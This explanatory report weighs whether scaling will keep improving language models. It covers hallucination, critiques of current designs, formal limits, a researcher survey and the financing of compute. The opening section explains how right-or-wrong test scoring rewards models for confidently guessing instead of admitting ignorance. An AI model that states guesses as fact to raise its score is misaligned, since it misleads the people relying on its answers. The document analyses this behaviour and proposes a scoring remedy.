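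Pretraining would produce some errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. To show this, Kalai and colleagues compared writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Suppose half the statements to be judged are valid and half are random errors. Then:

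error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text around the threshold. Pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. Since V/E and δ are both small, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements will be wrong in about 20% or more of what it writes.

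Models learn to judge spelling well because it follows patterns, and spelling errors disappear with scale. Birthdays follow no pattern, and while Einstein's appears many times in the training text, another person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or never. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's result that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be one that hasn't been seen before. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

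Other errors come from using a model poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined, including GPQA and SWE-bench, mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. On 10,000 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses will score about 27 points and state more than 9,900 falsehoods,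 while a model that admits ignorance will score zero.

The proposed remedy is to set a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and state the rule in the question. The average value of a guess becomes p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t:

| Chance of being right | No deduction | Threshold 50%, deduct 1 | Threshold 75%, deduct 3 | Threshold 90%, deduct 9 |
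|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

(The paper gives the deduction for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula makes it 3.)

The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, depends on how errors are scored. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the order. With a full point deducted, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions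 and the newer model −4, so both would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main tests are scored, because they expect a few extra hallucination tests to have little effect while many others reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. A single model can then adjust to each test and do best on all of them, whereas if the penalty for errors is unstated, a model that abstains more will do better on some tests and one that guesses more will do better on others.

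The argument fits the implementation view well. Its mathematics does not depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time, so replacing the architecture would not by itself remove the errors that come from pretraining. Some evidence also suggests that models have the information they need to be more cautious. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more questions than comparable models without reasoning. The later reasoning model o4-mini almost never declined. This difference looks more like a result of training choices than a fixed property of reasoning models.

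The argument is weakest where it links test scoring to model behavior. Kalai and colleagues offer a proof and a survey of tests, but no experiment showing that hallucinations fell when developers changed the scoring. The two models compared on SimpleQA differ in many ways besides how often they decline to answer. Better scoring also cannot give a model facts it lacks, and a model that often says "I don't know" may be of little use even if it is honest.

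Some researchers have argued that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this holds only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining, since a program that answered from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Such a program avoids errors by attempting few questions. Whether hallucination is avoidable also depends on how it is defined. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

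### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence that a model has a hidden ability is a weakness that disappears when people change the setup without changing the model's parameters. Step-by-step prompting provides this kind of evidence. Scaffolds are harder to judge because their builders can solve the problem themselves and write the solution into the software. A fair test would fix the scaffold first and then use problems its builders had never seen.

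To show that an ability can be trained, developers would need to train a model on some tasks and test it on different ones that require the same skill, because success on the trained tasks alone could be memorization. The best evidence that an ability comes with scale is a prediction based on smaller models and published before the larger one is trained.

Critics answer that fixing each failure separately is not a general solution. Patel put Sutton's objection to Amodei in his own words. Companies build separate training environments to teach models to use Excel, a web browser or the messaging program Slack, he said, but a system that learned as people do would not need them. If the real weakness is an inability to pick up new skills, each environment fixes one failure without correcting that inability.

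A defender can also use the three claims in turn to explain away any failure, first blaming the prompt, then a lack of training in the skill, and finally the model's size. Patel made a similar complaint about people who blame a model's failures on "diffusion", the time companies take to adopt a technology. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee takes longer to settle in than software that can read all the files in minutes. Amodei replied that legal and security reviews slow down large companies even when a product is easy to install.

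Amodei answered the argument about patches by saying that Anthropic does not aim to teach models every skill separately. Pretraining on a wide enough range of text led models to generalize to new kinds of text, and he expects reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of tasks to have the same effect. He said models already generalize from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he had some doubt about work such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Millidge also sees some generalization from reinforcement learning. Neither gave figures, and Patel noted that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known.

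A developer could settle much of this dispute by recording how much training each new skill takes. If the amount falls as the range of earlier tasks grows, the fixes for individual weaknesses are adding up to a general one. If learning the hundredth office program takes as much training as learning the tenth, the critics are right about the design, even though each fix works. Forecasters could still expect progress in that case, but it would depend on how many training environments companies can afford to build, and it would be slowest in jobs where every employer wants something different.

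A simpler answer to the charge that no failure could count against the view is to name the task and the date in advance, as Amodei did for Patel's video editor. He gave roughly even odds that an AI system would be as good as a human editor with six months on the job within one to three years, and at least a 95% chance that this would happen within ten. Failure to reach that level by early 2029 would therefore prove little, but failure to reach it by 2036 would be strong evidence against him.

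## The case that current weaknesses come from the design

Patel objected that each new training environment fixes one failure but not the underlying inability. Most critics of today's designs would agree, but they disagree about what the inability is. Gary Marcus blames the way neural networks represent knowledge, and Yann LeCun blames the data. François Chollet thinks the field mistakes stored skill for intelligence, and Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton find fault with how models learn. Their remedies also conflict, so an invention that satisfied one critic might not satisfy the others. Marcus wants engineers to build symbols and rules into AI systems, while Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* against building in human knowledge.

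Some of the critics, like the laboratory leaders, have money at stake. LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist. He raised a reported $1 billion for a company that builds an alternative to language models, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion, and Sutton has also co-founded a company.

### Marcus: rules that hold outside the training data

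Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks can learn their examples without learning the rule behind them. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he illustrates this with a small network trained to copy binary numbers. Every training example is even, so its last digit is 0. Given 1111, a person who has seen the examples answers 1111, but the network answers 1110. Each output digit has its own parameters, and those for the last digit were trained only to produce 0. A program with the rule "output = input" copies any number, because its variable can stand for anything.

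The network fails under distribution shift, when the cases it meets differ from those it was trained on. Marcus expects larger networks to fail in the same way whenever a case is unusual enough. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, written after a major AI conference in late 2025, he repeated that more data would not fix problems with hallucination, reasoning, outliers and generalization. He called for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and for world models, internal representations that let a system predict the effects of its actions.

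Defenders of scaling reply that transformers apply the same parameters at every position in the input, so what a transformer learns about copying at one position largely carries over to others. They add that a model can write and run a program, which gives it variables and exact rules without any change to the network.

The second reply gained support in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, found that Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each unfamiliar environment, recording the positions of objects and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", since he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. A defender of scaling can equally claim the result as support, because the model produced the symbols itself while working. Marcus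 noted that outsiders know little about how the system works, so they cannot tell how much of this ability OpenAI designed and how much came from training.

He called the robustness of the ability the key question and expected many problems on open-ended, real-world tasks. By November his emphasis had moved to the speed of improvement. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) allowed that reliability might be improving but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify the investment. This claim is weaker than saying that the design limits reliability, because it leaves open whether the problem will eventually go away.

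Some recent evidence favors hybrids of neural and symbolic systems. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a reasoning program with no neural network. Combined with a neural system, it scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than either did alone. They worked within a contest that limits computing power, where an efficient symbolic search helps more than it would at a company with a data center.

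### LeCun: text and the physical world

LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks that recognize images, argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In November 2026 he supported this with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 described in *仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about two megabytes a second. LeCun put both totals near 100 terabytes and concluded that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

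The arithmetic is roughly right. The text comes to between 60 and 90 terabytes. In 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds), the child receives about 115 terabytes, which is 1.3 to 1.9 times as much. The figure of 16,000 hours is also plausible, since it works out to 11 hours a day.

Equal numbers of bytes need not hold equal amounts of information, however, because much of any data is predictable from the rest. The loss of 1.94 in the earlier scaling-law example corresponds to about 2.8 bits, or 0.35 bytes, per token. A model with that loss could compress LeCun's 60 to 90 terabytes of text to between 7 and 11 terabytes. Vision is also repetitive, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next, and ordinary video compression can shrink a recording a hundredfold. But the retina discards a great deal before the signal reaches the optic nerve, so that ratio can't simply be applied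 to LeCun's figure for vision.

Even a fair count of information would not measure usefulness. A recording of static is almost impossible to compress, yet there is nothing to learn from it. One sentence in a physics textbook can state a law that a child would not discover in years of watching. But people rarely write down how a wet towel folds when it falls, and a robot that does laundry needs that information. LeCun's argument is stronger when it rests on the kinds of knowledge people leave out of text rather than on the byte count.

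Children blind from birth complicate the comparison, because they learn to speak and reason without those 115 terabytes, though they do have touch, hearing and movement. Sutskever raised another difficulty in 2025, recalling that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, even though five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and see little variety. Either evolution supplied much of the ability, or people learn far more than models do from the same amount of data.

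Supporters of scaling usually reply that companies already train leading models on images and sound, and could add far more video. The robotics chapter of a report by a panel of researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), casts doubt on that remedy. It argues that a system that only watches video does not learn how to act, because it never tests what its own actions cause. If so, LeCun's comparison also leaves out an important fact, that the child spends those 16,000 hours grabbing and dropping things.

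### A small model against one 660 times larger

On 29 October 2026, LeCun and a colleague published an experiment that bears on part of his view. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, they claim that a small, well-fed model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, but the experiment measured something narrower.

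In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained text encoders with 109 million parameters, using no images. An encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, ideally so that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. These encoders learned to give similar lists to different descriptions of the same picture, whereas language models learn by predicting the next token. A second part of the training objective kept the encoders from giving every text the same list. Systems of this type are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. The training text consisted of three captions for each of 940 million web images, the original and two written by an AI captioner.

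To test the text encoder, Balestriero and LeCun took 1,024 images with captions and an image encoder, DINOv2, which other researchers had trained without text. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to DINOv2 and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the text encoder. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten similar images. Choosing captions at random would match about 1% of them.

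| Text model | Parameters | Matching neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on different descriptions of the same image | 109 million | 18.4% |
| Same network and texts, predicting the next token | 109 million | 11.1% |
| Same network and texts, matching two damaged copies of one text | 109 million | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 15.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 15.1% |

The first three rows are the best evidence because they differ only in training objective. They show that what a network is trained to predict strongly affects how closely its arrangement of texts matches an image model's arrangement of pictures. Next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same level of agreement.

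The comparison with the larger models is less fair. The AI captioner had learned from paired images and text, so its captions gave the small encoder visual knowledge. In a smaller experiment, agreement fell from 10.7% to 6.0% when Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with paraphrases made from text alone. One of their four full-scale training runs used a different setting and reached only 12.1%, although the four still averaged 16.8%. The two large language models date from 2024.

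The small encoder also cannot hold a conversation, write a program or solve a problem. Agreement about which pictures resemble one another is very different from knowing what happens when someone pushes a glass off a table. The mathematical analysis explicitly excludes models that predict the results of actions, the kind LeCun wants to build.

Language models also came to agree better with image models as they grew, so next-token prediction can produce this ability, but it needs more text and compute. Each sample for the small encoder contained three texts, so next-token prediction needed about 14 times as much text, and roughly 14 times as much compute on the same network. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it will grow 14-fold in less than two years. Finding 14 times as much text would be harder, because the supply of human writing is nearly used up.

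### Chollet: skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argues that the field measures the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A system can buy skill at any single task with enough built-in knowledge or practice, so a high score does not reveal how good the system is at learning. For a single task, his formula is roughly:

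intelligence ∝ difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same level at an equally unfamiliar task, and each starts with built-in knowledge of 0.2 on Chollet's scale from zero to one. The first needs experience of 0.2 to get there, and the second needs 0.8. Chollet's measure divides by the sum of built-in knowledge and experience, which is 0.4 for the first system and 1.0 for the second, so the first counts as two and a half times as intelligent. By this standard, a language model trained on a vast amount of published text gets little credit for passing a law exam.

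Chollet has revised his view of particular models. When OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, he wrote that it adapted to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had, and models have since done well on harder versions of his test. He attributes this adaptability to the computation a model does while solving a problem, and thinks larger pretraining runs alone would not have produced it.

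A defender of scaling can accept the definition and still deny that it matters much for forecasts, because customers pay for skill. Each person has to learn law separately, but a company can train a model once and copy it to a billion users, so even inefficient learning may be cheap per user. Inefficient learning does limit models where experience is scarce, as in a new scientific field or a job that only one firm has. How much of the economy consists of such work is an empirical question, and neither the formula nor the tests measure it.

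### Sutskever: generalization

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was an early champion of scaling. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that a model could pass very hard tests and then, asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and asked to fix that, bring back the first. (Coding agents have improved a great deal since.)

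He suspected that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. That would matter little if models generalized well. He compared a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and people to a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. The second student will probably have the better career, because whatever let them learn so quickly will help with other things too.

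One reply is that evolution served as a long training run for people. Sutskever thinks this may explain human sight and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from few examples, so he concludes that people have a better way of learning. He says he has ideas about what it is but will not discuss them in public. He also concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the human method harder to copy.

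Scaling makes models learn from less data, but the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues suggests that the effect is small. With the published constants, even an infinitely large model would need about 320 billion tokens to match the loss that a model with 70 billion parameters reaches on 1.4 trillion. That is 4.4 times less data, or about 7.4 times less with the re-fitted constants. By comparison, a child hears something like 100 million words by early adolescence. The formula covers only pretraining with one method, and this calculation extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit it. It also leaves out how quickly a trained model can learn from its context. Still, it supports Sutskever on the narrow point that larger models of the same kind will not come close to human efficiency in pretraining.

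Another possible solution, which Patel suggested and Amodei is counting on, is to keep widening the range of training tasks. Sutskever did not think extending current methods would be enough. He thought 100 times the scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and that the field had returned to an "age of research". He still thinks the problem can be solved, and cites people as proof. He also expects large computers to help whoever solves it build the best system.

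### Sutton: learning from experience

Sutton's objection is more basic. He told Patel in September 2025, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. An agent that learns from experience acts, observes the result and corrects its expectations. A language model in conversation has no goal that would make one reply better than another, and a surprising answer from the user does not change its parameters.

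Patel objected that models do change course within a conversation, as when one identifies an error in its approach to a mathematics problem and starts again. Reinforcement learning had also given models a goal, getting the right answer, and they had achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn the consequences of an action in the world by observing them.

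In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning differ less than Sutton thinks. He likened predicting a token and being corrected to reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts one token. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilization. He expects language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors that follow Sutton's ideas.

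Sutton also claims that nothing in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, favors solutions that generalize well. Where models do generalize, he credits researchers who tried many designs and kept those that worked. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found evidence against the strong form of this claim in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016). Networks large enough to memorize randomly labeled images still did well on unseen images when trained with the true labels, even though they could have fit the training data by memorizing it. This is little evidence of how well networks handle images unlike those in the training set, which is Marcus's concern.

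Sutton's position in 2026 rests on what he calls the big world hypothesis. He told Sequoia Capital that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. Anything a model learns in advance will therefore be a crude approximation, which the model has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. He calls using synthetic data, generated by models or simulators, "a big mistake", because a simulated world is always small. His co-founder Khurram Javed added that human experts have to decide which synthetic data are good, so their knowledge limits what models can learn from the data.

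The hosts answered that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that teams of engineers kept correcting those simulators against the real world, and asked why the agent should not make those corrections itself. Hiring engineers to do this makes sense for cars, where the market is enormous, but much less for a task only a few people need.

Sutton and Javed propose a remedy for catastrophic forgetting. In ordinary training, one setting determines how much every parameter changes in response to an example. They want each parameter to have its own setting, which the system also learns, so that most of the network barely changes and keeps what it has already learned. They would also keep adding new random units, because a network gradually uses up the randomness it started with and loses its ability to learn. Javed said that companies could not apply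 this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from the start.

Some products already update their parameters after release. Javed mentioned the programming tool Cursor, which collects data from many users and retrains its models on it. He considers this inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else. A reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argued instead that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not, for example if the model keeps good notes. This argument works for facts and instructions, but less well for the practiced judgment that Patel's video editors acquire.

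### Formal limits

Some critics rely on mathematical proofs instead of observed failures. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that every language model gives wrong answers to some questions. Their method is to list all possible models and all possible questions, and then choose the correct answers so that each model is wrong at least once:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
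|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 answers | **A** | B | A |
| Model 2 answers | B | **B** | A |
| Model 3 answers | A | A | **B** |
| Correct answer | B | A | A |

The proof numbers the models and pairs each with a question whose correct answer is defined to differ from that model's answer. Since the list can include every model anyone could build, every model must get at least one question wrong. The proof is sound, but it applies equally to any computer program, including the symbolic systems that Marcus recommends. It also gives no reason to think that anyone would ask the questions a model must get wrong.

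Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model whose probabilities match its training data must invent some facts. This result is closer to practice and explains the earlier birthday example.

A third result concerns what a transformer can compute in one pass. A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the tokens at once. Longer inputs therefore get more calculation but no more sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this restricts transformers with limited numerical precision to problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, such a transformer cannot, in one pass, track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles.

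In practice, the limit may matter only for very long sequences of shuffles. A network could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This would take ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and 20 for about a million. Large models have many more layers than that, although training may not find this method. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that the limit largely disappears when the model can write down intermediate steps. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can follow the cups. With more steps, it can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

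The ways around each proof differ:

| Result | Main assumptions | Longer reasoning | Tools | Saying "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model errs somewhere | Any answer but the correct one counts as a hallucination | Does not help | Do not help, since a model with tools is still a program | Helps only if abstaining no longer counts as an error |
| Models that match their data invent facts | The facts follow no pattern, and the model always answers | Cannot supply a fact the model never learned | Help if they can look up the fact | Avoids the error |
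| One pass cannot solve some long problems | Fixed number of layers, limited precision, inputs of any length | Removes the limit if the steps grow with the problem | Help if they do the calculation | Avoids a false answer but leaves the problem unsolved |

LeCun has often stressed that errors accumulate in long reasoning. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that n steps all go right is (1 − e)ⁿ. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong on average, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. A model that finds and repairs 99% of its errors would complete the same chain 99% of the time. The chance of success therefore depends on how well the model checks its work, which training can change, and is not fixed by producing one token at a time.

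### What AI researchers thought in 2025

Critics often cite a survey that AAAI ran for its March 2025 report to show that most of the field agrees with them. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses that the report's panel saw in current systems, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events.

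Of the 475 respondents, about 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group. About 20% were students. The people who train the largest models were probably a small minority. The 76% may also be a share of fewer than 475 people, since respondents could choose their topics and only slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If the same share answered the question behind the 76%, about 200 people gave that answer.

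The wording covers all current approaches, not just language models, which makes the result more striking, but it does not define "current". A respondent who considered reasoning models a new approach could expect them to succeed and still answer "unlikely". The survey is also 21 months old, and OpenAI had released the first reasoning model only six months before the report appeared.

The answers give Marcus some support. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The survey had no question on whether a neural network that writes its own symbols, as GPT-6 Astra does, would count as symbolic.

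## Whether spending on compute can keep growing

Finding out what much larger models can do requires someone to pay to train and run them, and so far companies have paid. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

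The world's supply of computing capacity is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

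The figures for the two companies are in dollars, while those for the world are in computing capacity. A dollar usually buys about 30% more computation each year, so a company that quadruples its spending should get about five times as much compute. But the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which offset some of that gain. Fourfold growth is therefore a reasonable guess for Anthropic's compute as well as its spending.

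### How long two companies can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the total supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much their shares could still grow. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. Installation takes time, so between 12 and 16 million were probably running. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had a little over one million.

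Together they had perhaps 15–20% of the working total. Adding Elon Musk's xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta brings the share to somewhat under half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, or serves smaller AI developers and cloud customers.

Suppose the two leaders hold 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. After t years their share is:

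share = 20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles to 40% after 2.4 years and reaches 80% after 4.8, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5 and 5 years. Counting from May 2026, when Epoch AI published the estimate, the leaders would reach 80% in early 2031.

The result depends heavily on how fast the world's supply grows. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that total supply had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the leaders' share doubles in 1.6 years and reaches 80% in 3.2 years, in the summer of 2029. If four or five companies grow this fast instead of two, they will reach the limit of the world's supply even sooner.

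After that, the leaders can grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to install four times as much capacity each year as the year before. Even with cheaper computation, capital expenditure would have to more than double annually. Doubling alone would take it from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, as is usual, spending would have to roughly triple annually and would reach $27 trillion in 2030, around a fifth of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

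### Who lends the money and who bears the loss

Most of the data centers belong to hyperscalers, the large cloud companies that use them for their own services and rent out the rest. For years Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Oracle could pay for construction from the cash their businesses brought in. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that their combined capital expenditure was on track to exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

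Lenders have been willing to finance AI, though at a higher price. *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026) reports an estimate by JPMorgan, which earns fees on bond sales, that the hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of high-grade debt. The bank said AI bonds had weakened that summer because investors wanted better terms, not because the market had run out of capacity.

The weakness was mild for most borrowers. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026) reports that investors bought about $75 billion of additional bonds in June and July. The extra interest some hyperscalers pay over government bonds then rose by about 0.15 percentage points. Oracle fared much worse, with the extra interest on its bonds nearing junk-bond levels after S&P Global cut its credit rating.

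Borrowing also costs more for everyone. According to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026), US government bond yields had reached their highest level since 2008 by September. Bonds from six hyperscalers made up about 5% of the main index of high-grade US corporate debt, twice their share two years earlier. Funds that limit how much they hold of one industry will eventually have to stop buying them, even if the companies are sound.

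Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at a harder case, a young company without a long record of steady income. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, all borrowed by companies that exist only for these projects.

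The largest deal pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. A special-purpose company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips in racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the hardware that secures it.

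Senior lenders provide $30 billion, most of it at 5.75% interest. Junior lenders provide $4.5 billion at 8.5%. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale go to the senior lenders first, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Junior lenders get only what remains after the senior lenders have their money back. With the whole debt outstanding, a sale would divide the losses like this:

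| The racks sell for | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | $2.5 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Nothing | $1 billion | $4.5 billion | $29 billion |

(The table is a simplification. Anthropic will have repaid part of the debt before the last racks arrive.)

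The buildings have a similar arrangement. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment toward the debt. The lenders there still charge 7.75% interest, probably because construction could run late and Google's protection is limited.

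Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. The $4.5 billion of junior debt is good evidence for this, because those lenders accepted Anthropic's credit risk without Broadcom's protection. But most of the money came with a supplier's guarantee, and guarantees are harder to scale up. Broadcom and its partners describe the deal as the first in a program of more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. If suppliers backed $30 billion of debt for every gigawatt, they would guarantee about $600 billion in total.

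The risks are also closely connected. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI collapsed. The same collapse would lower the resale value of the racks, so Broadcom would have to pay more while its income from selling chips fell.

### Chips, power and data

Rising prices suggest that chips were scarcer than loans in 2026. High-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI processor quickly enough to keep it busy, made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Manufacturers can add production, but new equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and longer to work well. They also have to judge whether the demand will still exist when a new factory opens.

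More hyperscalers now design their own chips. Morgan Stanley expects these chips to grow from 34% of new capacity in 2025 to 66% in 2028, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?* (2026). This weakens Nvidia's hold on the market but does less to increase the total supply of chips, because the new designs need the same kinds of memory and advanced factories as Nvidia's.

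Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer hardware runs agents better than its raw speed implies. Counting H100-equivalents therefore understates the growth in how much AI work the world can run, although it remains a fair guide to training.

The price of electricity matters less than how soon a data center can get it. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Doubling the electricity price would add less than $0.9 billion a year, which is little compared with leaving $38 billion of equipment idle. Developers therefore pay well for sites that already have a grid connection and permits. Three of Anthropic's five new sites come from companies that started out mining bitcoin and had secured power for it.

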